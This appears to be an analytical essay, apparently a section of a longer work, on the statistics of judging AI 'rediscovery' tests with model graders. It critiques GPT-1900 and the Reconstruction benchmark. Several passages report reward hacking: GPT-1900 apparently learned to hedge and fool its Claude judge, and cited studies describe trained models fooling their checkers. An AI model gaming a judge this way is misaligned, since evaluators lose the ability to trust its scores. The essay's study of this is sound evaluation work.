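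A later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It repeatedly draws several human grades for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. Different people can grade different texts, which helps when each text is thousands of words long. By default, the judge may increase the graders' disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by at most a tenth. If three people reach an alpha of 0.80, it may therefore fall by at most 0.02. Replacing one of them with the judge from the 200-text example would lower alpha to roughly 0.5, so that judge would fail. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, so the new test catches the judge's false matches.

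Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed. With the best prompt for each judge, 95 passed. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for the judge to preserve. Agreement between the two experts who compared research questions was close to that limit.

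Both tests treat the human graders' shared judgments as correct, even when hindsight has biased them. Suppose three philosophers grade the 100 essays on knowledge described earlier, and all of them accept the 15 that only hint at Gettier's argument. A judge that also accepts those 15 passes the alternative annotator test with a perfect score. A judge that correctly rejects them scores 85%, which on 100 essays isn't significantly better than the required 80%, so it fails. If the graders instead don't know the argument and reject those 15 essays, the results are reversed.

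## Correcting and reporting the rediscovery rate

A judge's match rate is a poor estimate of the rediscovery rate because it includes false matches and leaves out matches the judge missed. If the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can estimate how many texts really state the idea. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wrote about medical tests, where false positives and missed cases likewise make the share of people who test positive a poor estimate of the share who have the disease.

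### The correction for an imperfect judge

The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of texts stating the idea that it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of texts lacking the idea that it rejects. Specificity is 1 minus the false-match rate. If θ is the true rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

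θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 13% of a system's essays, and the control texts show a sensitivity of 90% and a false-match rate of 8%. The true rate is then (0.13 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 6%. In 1,000 essays, about 61 state the idea, and the judge accepts 55 of them. It also accepts 75 of the 939 that don't state it, so only 42% of its 130 matches are correct.

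If the false-match rate is 13%, the estimate falls to zero, because the judge would accept 13% of the essays even if none stated the idea. At 15%, the estimate is negative. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. In a rediscovery test, a negative estimate probably results from chance or from control texts that are harder to grade than the system's essays.

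The match rate also limits how high the false-match rate can be, because a test's false-positive rate can't exceed its overall positive rate unless the test does worse than chance. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this fact to check a mass testing programme in Slovakia. Similarly, unless it does worse than chance, a judge that accepts 13% of a large set of essays can't have a false-match rate much above 13% on those essays, whatever its false-match rate on the controls.

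### Why rare rediscoveries are hard to measure

A small mistake about the false-match rate matters much more when few texts state the idea. This table applies the correction to two observed rates, with a sensitivity of 90%:

| Assumed false-match rate | True rate if the judge accepts 13% | True rate if the judge accepts 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.5% | 52.3% |
| 8% | 6.1% | 50.0% |
| 13% | 0% | 46.8% |

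When about half the texts state the idea, uncertainty about the grader's false positive rate changes the estimate by only a few percentage points. When few texts do, the same uncertainty leaves a range from no rediscoveries to one in ten. For rare ideas, the grader's sensitivity matters much less than its false positive rate. If the sensitivity were 80% or 100% instead of 90%, the estimate of 6.1% would become 6.9% or 5.4%.

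Epidemiologists had this problem in 2020, when a Stanford team tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies and 1.5% tested positive. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the test's specificity as 99.5%, with a plausible range down to 98.8%. At 98.8%, false positives would account for most of the 1.5%.

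### Putting the controls into the interval

The tester estimates the judge's error rates from a limited number of texts, so the interval around the corrected rate has to include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the observed match rate in n candidate texts. The judge's specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ texts that lack the idea, and its sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ texts that state it. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate, with slight adjustments for small samples.

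Suppose the judge accepted 39 of 300 essays, 8 of 100 controls that lack the idea, and 54 of 60 controls that state it. The corrected rate is again about 6%, but its interval runs from 0% to 13%. A tester who treated the error rates as exact would get an interval of roughly 1% to 11% and wrongly conclude that the system had almost certainly found the idea at least once.

Grading more essays won't solve this, because even with unlimited essays, the 100 controls would leave an interval of 0% to 11%. With 300 essays and 1,000 controls that lack the idea, the interval would be 1.5% to 12%. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the controls between the two kinds, which for this judge gives about six texts that lack the idea for each one that states it.

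### Correcting with human grades

The tester can also base the correction on human grades of the system's own texts. *Prediction-powered inference* compares the judge with people on a random sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's match rate on the remaining texts:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the remaining texts − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample).

In the earlier example of 200 randomly chosen texts, the judge accepted 13% and people accepted 5%, a difference of 8 points. If the judge accepts 14% of 2,000 further texts, subtracting those 8 points gives a corrected rate of 6%. The tester doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-match rate separately.

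This simple version can be less precise than using the people's rate alone. The 6% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, while the people's 5% has a margin of about 3 points. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets of texts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best fraction, which is about 0.27 here. The result is 5% + 0.27 × (14% − 13%), or 5.3%, with a margin of about 2.7 points.

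The judge's 2,000 extra verdicts therefore add about as much precision as 47 more human grades. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's grades and human grades, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The squared correlation in this example is 0.21.

Arawjo recommends correcting the scores no matter how well the judge agrees with people. In one simulation with yes-or-no grades and a judge with a kappa of 0.81, uncorrected tests had a false positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades per condition, but that is too few for a rare idea. If 5% of texts state the idea, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none that do.

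The sample recommended for checking the judge contains 100 texts it accepted and 100 it rejected, so the tester has to weight the results by the shares of all texts that the judge accepted and rejected. Suppose the judge accepted 13% of all the texts, and people find the idea in 31 of the 100 accepted texts and 1 of the 100 rejected ones. The true rate is about 0.13 × 31% + 0.87 × 1%, or 4.9%. Counting 32 matches in 200 texts without weighting would give 16%. The one match among the rejected texts contributes almost a fifth of the estimate, so people should check the rejected texts carefully.

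Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples if people graded a random sample of the tested texts. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the idea is more common in the human-graded texts than in the others, while Rogan and Gladen's correction remains valid if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. The tester chooses what share of the control texts are matches, so a tester who relies on control texts must use Rogan and Gladen's correction.

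A random sample is usually the better basis for the final rate, because people grade what the system actually wrote. Lee and colleagues also give a condition for their corrected estimate to be more precise than human grading alone. At a true rate of 6%, the judge with 90% sensitivity and an 8% false-match rate doesn't meet that condition. Even if the judge graded unlimited essays, the corrected estimate would have about twice the variance of an estimate from people grading a random sample of essays as large as the calibration set.

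Neither correction removes false matches that the human graders share with the judge.

### What repeated attempts do

Many tests give the system several attempts and count a success if any of them matches. If the false-match rate is 5% per attempt and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, over five attempts and 64% over twenty. A system that tried twenty times at each of ten ideas and found none would be credited with about six rediscoveries.

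If the system writes nearly the same essay every time, the judge's errors won't be independent and the inflation will be smaller. The tester can measure the inflation by having the judge grade groups of twenty realistic controls that lack the idea and counting the groups with at least one match.

Asking the judge about each text several times and taking a majority vote may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers fool the judge on 75% of calls, and the other 40% fool it on 5%. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because answers that fool the judge on most calls pass every time.

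False matches also make up more of the successes when the idea is hard to find. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the share of all answers that are right, ε is the false-match rate and ρ is the share that the checker accepts. With a false-match rate of 5%, at most a quarter of the matches can be false if the judge accepts one essay in five. If it accepts only one in twenty, all of them could be.

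Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among model-written programs that passed a basic set of tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail a thorough set. Extra attempts may therefore inflate a weak system's score more than a strong one's. The tester should give every system the same number of attempts and report the match rate per text as well. People should also read every text that counts as a success, which is usually manageable when successes are rare.

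### When the error rates don't carry over

Rogan and Gladen's correction works only if the judge makes errors on the candidate essays as often as it did on the controls. In the invented control results given earlier, the judge accepted 20% of the near misses but only 5.3% of all the controls that lacked the idea. Using 5.3% turns an observed rate of 13% into a corrected rate of about 9%. But if half the candidate essays that lack the idea are near misses, the false-match rate on those essays is nearly 11%, which lowers the corrected rate to about 3%. The usual interval doesn't include this uncertainty, so the tester should show how the result changes with different mixes of controls.

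A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with multiple-choice biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B.

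Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but in the raw verdicts it was 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The shared rates didn't match each model's own, and dividing by a small denominator magnified the resulting error. PPI++, which used separate human grades for each model, placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

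A judge's errors on a modern model's essays may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on a vintage model's. The tester needs human grades for each system. If the judge's quality is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim.

### Systems trained or selected on the judge's score

A system trained to score well with a judge can learn to write texts that the judge wrongly accepts. Controls from before that training may then understate the false-match rate. This is a concern for GPT-1900, whose training included rewards from a judge.

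*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checkers used in training, describes a model trained on a weak judge's grades of medical answers. The share of new rubric credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but in another experiment the trained model's outputs also fooled the separate judge meant to check them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) regrades outputs from systems trained against a judge, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and gives credit only when all three agree. If a system's scores improve with its training judge but not with this panel, it has probably learned to exploit the training judge. In a rediscovery test, all three models would usually know the target idea, so people who don't know it should also grade essays the system writes after training.

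Even without training, choosing the best version of a system inflates its measured rediscovery rate, though by less than training does. Suppose ten versions each write 100 essays, none of which states the idea, and the judge has a false-match rate of 8%. By luck, the best version will have a match rate of about 12%, which the correction turns into a rediscovery rate of about 5%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this kind of overestimate.

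The tester can remove the effect of luck by having the chosen version write new essays and reporting only the results from those. New essays won't help if the version won because its usual style misleads the judge, since they will probably have the same style.

### What a report should contain

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for tests that use model judges. Adapted to rediscovery, a report should include:

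- the reference, the rubric and the judge's full prompt, with the rule for partial matches
- the judge's exact version and settings, and whether anyone used its scores to train or select the system
- the number of attempts for each idea, and how many had to match for a success
- the judge's sensitivity, and its false-match rate for each type of control, with the number of texts
- how the tester sampled texts for human grading, whether the graders knew the idea, how well they agreed with one another and with the judge, and what share of the judge's matches they confirmed
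- the raw match rate and the corrected rate, with the method of correction and an interval that includes uncertainty from the controls or human grades
- the results from each judge separately, as well as any combined verdict
- the candidate texts and control texts, with the judge's verdicts and the passages it quoted.

A report on a rediscovery test should include the texts that the judge graded, though neither checklist requires this. Readers could then check a claim that a system found Gettier's argument by looking for the sentence that draws his conclusion. If the texts are too long to print, the report can link to the full set and print every passage that the judge counted as a match.

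## Two published tests examined: GPT-1900 and Reconstruction

In 2026 Michael Hla released GPT-1900, a vintage model with about 3.3 billion parameters, trained on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He asked it about three subjects on which nineteenth-century physics broke down:

- the *ultraviolet catastrophe*, a false prediction that hot objects radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths
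- the *photoelectric effect*, in which light frees electrons from a metal only if its frequency is high enough
- relativity.

*Reconstruction*, published that August, is a much larger test, with seven current models and 643 recent papers.

### How GPT-1900 learned from its judge

*GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* lists the stages in which Hla trained GPT-1900. The model trained first on general text, then on physics texts, and then on 32,489 sample conversations that taught it to answer questions. The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which GPT-1900 answered physics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

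Claude knew the later physics, and here any over-reading could change what the model wrote as well as its grades. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one trained version, names the training method as REINFORCE. On average, this method pushes a model toward a kind of answer in proportion to

(how often the model gives it) × (its score − the average score).

Suppose the average score is 1. One answer in ten is vague but suggestive, and a judge that reads too much into it gives it 2. One answer in a thousand states the discovery and gets 5. The push toward each kind of answer is its frequency times its margin above the average score: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for vague answers and 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 for explicit ones. With these invented numbers, training would favour vagueness 25 times as strongly, even though the judge scores explicit answers much higher.

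Hla similarly reports that the model hedged by listing every possible conclusion, so that the right one was somewhere in the answer. He also penalized incoherent answers, which should discourage gibberish but not necessarily hedging, since a list of incompatible conclusions can be coherent. Grading only the conclusion that an answer endorses would address the hedging more directly, and grading a few control texts that list every option would have exposed the weakness before training began.

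Hla thinks the model probably learned to fool the judge, and he calls his evaluations "very vibes based". Claude's scores can't show whether the model got better at physics or at writing answers that Claude rates highly.

The scores also leak information about the target idea, because the judge already has the answer and gives higher marks as the model gets closer to it. Over enough rounds, the scores could lead the model to the idea without it working the idea out from the evidence, even if every modern book had been removed from its training data.

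How much this matters depends on how similar the training problems were to the test questions. Hla describes version 6 as trained to reason about observations that contradict older physics, and his examples are the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. His test also covers the first two. A cleaner design would keep one discovery out of the training problems and test the model on it.

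### Gravity and the medium of light

In one answer, GPT-1900 proposed that gravity pulls on the medium of light. Nineteenth-century physicists called this medium the ether and thought light was a wave in it. Hla called the answer somewhat similar to gravity bending spacetime, which is the central idea of Einstein's general relativity.

A reference for that idea could have three components:

1. Space and time together have a geometry that can vary.
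2. Matter and energy shape that geometry.
3. Gravity is an effect of the geometry on how things move, rather than a force that pulls them.

The proposal contains none of them. It treats gravity as a pull, which conflicts with the third. It contains nothing about time, and it puts a substance in space, whereas Einstein changed the geometry of space. It does include the claim that gravity acts on whatever carries light. A reader might infer from this that light bends near a heavy body, which general relativity also predicts, but that shared prediction doesn't make the two theories the same.

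A modern reader can easily read general relativity into "gravity pulls on the medium", though the phrase mentions neither spacetime nor curvature. Popular explanations of the theory show a heavy ball weighing down a rubber sheet, and the phrase describes that picture quite well. The reader only has to think of the medium as spacetime and the pull as curvature.

The proposal is also close to an idea physicists already had. In 1899 Hendrik Lorentz published a short paper on Max Planck's suggestion that gravity might compress the ether around the Earth. They were trying to explain observations of starlight, and neither was proposing that space is curved. Someone who knew only this older idea could have written GPT-1900's sentence, so the sentence should earn no credit under the rule for excluding earlier ideas.

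Hla said only that the two ideas were somewhat similar, but a test that counts partial matches could record this answer as a rediscovery of general relativity.

A follow-up question about clocks could help tell the two ideas apart. General relativity implies that a clock at the foot of a tower runs slightly slower than one at the top. A pull on the ether gives no obvious reason to expect that.

### What GPT-1900 may have read, and how many versions there were

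Hla shares his models on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models and data, under the name mhla. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model trained on 22 billion tokens "includes some post-1900 data". Hla therefore trained a separate version from scratch on only pre-1900 text. The descriptions don't identify which of the two produced the answers he discusses.

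A second problem with the dates is that the physics texts behind versions 6 and 11 of the reasoning model run up to 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. In 1900 Planck explained the radiation from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts, and in 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity as atoms changing into other elements. The texts could include both explanations. Hla describes *GPT-1905*, a related model trained on text from before 1905, as knowing Planck's early work.

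GPT-1900 may have read the solution to the ultraviolet catastrophe. The photoelectric effect is a safer test because Einstein's explanation didn't appear until 1905, though the unspecified later data leave some doubt about whether the model had read that too.

The published score also needs caution because some of it was probably luck. Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but he chose that copy because it came from the point in training where the score peaked. *GPT-1900 Drafts*, by mhla, lists four more numbered versions of the same kind of training and five of a related kind, and Hla recommends version 11 as the best. He also says users may need to adjust the *temperature*, a setting for how random the output is, to get good results. Each change of version or setting counts as another attempt.

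GPT-1900 shows that a small model trained mostly on old text can write sentences that remind a modern reader of later physics. It doesn't provide a rediscovery rate, because Claude Sonnet 4's false-match rate on these answers wasn't measured and there is no blinded grading to compare its grades with.

The most useful addition would be blinded grading of new answers, which another researcher could do because Hla published the models. The researcher would fix one version, one temperature and the number of answers in advance, generate answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and mix the two sets. Readers who don't know the physics would then mark which components each answer states. If Claude's scores rose during training but the readers found no more components in the later answers than in the earlier ones, Hla's suspicion would be right. Testing the pre-1900-only version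 would matter most if the readers did find a discovery, because only then would anyone need to ask where it came from.

### How Reconstruction measured recovery

The papers in *Reconstruction* came from a leading machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, and five Nature journals covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each paper, a model received the titles and abstracts of the works the paper cited, under anonymous labels, and wrote five hypotheses about the paper's idea. Other models then judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis matched the paper's title and abstract.

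Researchers choose a paper's references after they have the idea, so the bibliography partly reflects the idea and gives the model a strong hint. The test measures whether a model can work backward from such a list, which is probably easier than finding the idea in a whole field's literature.

The seven models' average match rates ranged from 5.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The team then combined the four best models in a pipeline. Each model wrote five hypotheses, the others reviewed them, and the original model could revise them. A tournament then picked five of the twenty hypotheses. The pipeline's match rate was 36.0%, about 2.4 times that of the best single model.

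Several parts of this design are sound. Each judge saw one hypothesis at a time, without its author listed, and no judge graded its own work. Nobody could look up the answer while generating hypotheses. The team publishes the judge's prompt and the results for each field, and acknowledges that it has not yet compared the judges' grades with people's.

### What the judges counted as a match

The rubric requires a hypothesis to describe "the same core research idea" as the paper. Under the prompt, the judge must reject hypotheses that are generic or only loosely related, and ignore anything it knows about the paper beyond the title and abstract. The judge must also give a reason in a sentence or two, but doesn't have to quote the hypothesis. Since the reference is an abstract and not a list of components, each judge has to decide which parts are the core.

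The appendix includes two examples labeled borderline, but the judges were unanimous on both. The examples therefore show a clear match and a clear non-match, but not how the judges handled the cases in between.

The non-match is reassuring because it shows that these judges evidently don't accept a hypothesis just because it has the right topic. The paper tracked how a *magnon condensate*, in which many small magnetic waves share a single quantum state, acquires a common rhythm. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed making two condensates overlap and looking for interference. This proposal involved the same material and a closely related phenomenon but addressed a different question. Every judge rejected both it and the pipeline's longer version.

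The paper measured how much language models memorise, as distinct from learning general patterns. It estimated their capacity to memorise at about 3.6 bits per parameter and found that they start to generalise once that capacity is full. It also worked out how a model's capacity and the amount of training data affect whether someone can tell which texts the model was trained on.

Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, proposed training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measuring the bits stored per parameter. This describes the paper's central method well, but leaves out what happens when a model's capacity is full and the work on identifying which texts a model was trained on. A proposal can't be expected to include the result of an experiment nobody has run, but the rubric should specify which findings are optional.

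The pipeline's version also distinguishes three kinds of memorised information and aims for capacity curves "rather than a presumed universal constant". The paper's best-known result is close to a constant, so this aim arguably points away from it. The judges accepted the hypothesis anyway, probably because they considered the method central. That is defensible, but another grader could disagree without misreading either text.

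This is also an awkward example because Kimi K3 may have memorized the paper instead of inferring its idea from the references. The paper came out in 2025, and the team estimates that Kimi's training data run to March 2026.

### How much the judges' leniency matters

The team reports that Claude and GPT were more lenient judges than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai. Its results also let readers compare the four models in the pipeline with the three left out (Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen). The last column below is calculated from the other two.

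| Who wrote the hypotheses | All six other models as judges | The three other pipeline models | The three models outside the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.3% | 14.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 12.8% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3% | 11.2% | 7.4% |

The pipeline's own models accepted more hypotheses on average in every row, and only they judged the pipeline's hypotheses. The 2.4 ratio accounts for part of this difference because its single-model rates came from the same four models.

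Judges disagreed more about the pipeline's hypotheses than about a single model's. The standard deviation of their match rates, averaged over the six fields, was about 9.5 percentage points for the pipeline, whose average match rate was 36%, and 4.1 for Claude. But relative to the average match rates, the disagreement was nearly the same (26% for the pipeline and 28% for Claude). The pipeline's larger spread may only mean that lenient judges accept more hypotheses of every kind, so it is weak evidence that its hypotheses were unusually misleading.

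False matches could still account for some of the gain if the judges made more of them on the pipeline's hypotheses. If the judges made no errors on Claude's hypotheses, its true rate was 14.5%. The pipeline's true rate could then be that low only if the judges accepted about 25% of its non-matching hypotheses, since 0.145 + 0.855 × 0.25 is about 0.36. That seems high for judges that rejected the magnon proposals, but no one has measured the rate. If the false-match rate were the same for both, applying the correction formula would increase the pipeline's relative advantage.

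### Longer hypotheses and more candidates

The pipeline's hypotheses averaged 114 words and the four single models' averaged 56. A longer hypothesis can match more of an abstract. For a rough upper estimate, suppose doubling the length gives a hypothesis two independent chances to match. The four models' hypotheses matched 12.6% of the time on average, which would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.126)², or about 24%. The pipeline's rate was 35.6% with every paper counted equally, so length would explain nearly half of the difference. The real effect is probably smaller, because extra words usually elaborate the same proposal and can introduce a mismatch.

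Selection is another possible explanation, because the pipeline kept five of twenty candidates. The team estimated its effect using the unrevised hypotheses. The tournament had five slots, each with one candidate from every model. Picking at random in each slot would give the 12.6% average. With advance knowledge of the judges' verdicts, picking the best candidate in each slot would give 30.8%, and picking the best five of all twenty would give 44.5%.

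The pipeline beat the first kind of cheating, so choosing among unchanged hypotheses can't fully explain the result unless the judges also applied different standards. The team takes this as a sign that review and revision helped. That may be true, but revision also made the hypotheses longer. The tournament's instructions favoured claims that were "more specific and coherent", and the same models picked the winners and later graded them. The models weren't given the real abstract when picking winners, which limits the problem, but the same style could still help a hypothesis in both the tournament and the final grading.

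### Why success per paper hardly changed

The pipeline looks much less impressive when measured by how many papers' ideas it found. At least one of its hypotheses matched for 57.1% of papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field. In chemistry and medicine, the pipeline did slightly worse.

The two measures differ because the pipeline's matches were concentrated in fewer papers. On papers with at least one match, about 62% of the pipeline's hypotheses matched, compared with about 26% for the single models. These shares are estimated by dividing the match rate by the success rate. The pipeline often proposed several versions of the same successful idea. That is valuable to a scientist who will pursue only one hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the pipeline can recover ideas that single models miss.

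This comparison is slightly unfair to the pipeline. A judge could not grade hypotheses it had written, so on average each judge saw only 3.75 of the five winners and had fewer chances to find a match. The pipeline's success rate would probably have been somewhat higher if every judge had graded all five.

Repeated attempts also make both success rates sensitive to false matches. If the judges falsely accepted 5% of single-model hypotheses, made independent errors and missed no real matches, about 42% of papers would have a real match, rather than 55.1%. At a false-match rate of 10%, about 24% would.

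The team's 95% interval for the pipeline's advantage, 2.3 to 2.6 times, covers only the random variation in which papers were sampled, not this uncertainty.

### Papers that no model should have read

The strongest part of *Reconstruction* is a separate analysis of 236 papers that first became public after March 22, 2026. *Reconstruction* estimates that none of the seven models had training data from after that date. Some developers don't publish their training cutoffs, so for those models it subtracts 116 days from the release date, the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the models with known cutoffs. This is cautious because it puts the estimated cutoffs fairly late.

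On these papers, the best single model's match rate was 12.4% and the pipeline's was 31.1%, down from 39.6% on the older papers. Memory may explain some of the drop, but the team points out that the two groups contain different papers and a different mix of fields. In medicine, the pipeline scored 41.6% on both groups. If the cutoffs are right, memory therefore can't explain most of the matches.

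The judges should not have read the newer papers either, so any over-reading with those papers would have to come from the abstract or general knowledge of the field.

The existing verdicts could show whether training on a paper makes a judge more likely to accept a hypothesis. Gemini's training data end in January 2025 and those of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in February 2026. Of the 643 papers, 277 became public between those dates, so they may be in GPT's training data but should not be in Gemini's. The 333 later papers should be in neither. Both models graded the same hypotheses from the other five models. If GPT accepts more of them than Gemini does, and the difference is larger on the 277 papers than on the 333, GPT's training on the papers is a likely reason. Whether the model that wrote the hypotheses had also trained on the papers wouldn't explain the difference, because both judges graded the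 same text.

The comparison should be made within each field, since a judge may be more lenient about chemistry than about physics. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that the same holds for famous ideas, because a model has probably seen a recent paper only a few times, if at all. The comparison would still come close to the missing experiment on judges' knowledge, and it requires no new grading.

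### Which checks would change Reconstruction's conclusions

*Reconstruction* supports two claims, and each needs its own check. The first is that single models recover the idea in roughly 6–13% of their hypotheses. Human grading could change this claim more than the other, because the figure depends entirely on what the judges counted as a match. Researchers in the same fields who haven't read the papers could grade a random sample of accepted and rejected hypotheses against a list of components. If they confirmed only half of the judges' matches and found no others, Claude's 13.3% would fall to less than 7%.

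The second claim is that the pipeline does about 2.4 times as well as the best single model. The most informative check would be to grade both sets of hypotheses again at the same length, using Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, which took no part in the pipeline. Another model could shorten the pipeline's hypotheses to about 56 words without seeing the abstracts. The 236 newest papers would be the best place to start, since a model that had read a paper might add the paper's idea to the hypothesis while shortening it. If the advantage disappeared, the likely explanation would be length or the choice of judges. Any advantage that remained could still come partly from having twenty candidates, which the team plans to test by letting a single model choose its best five from twenty of its own.
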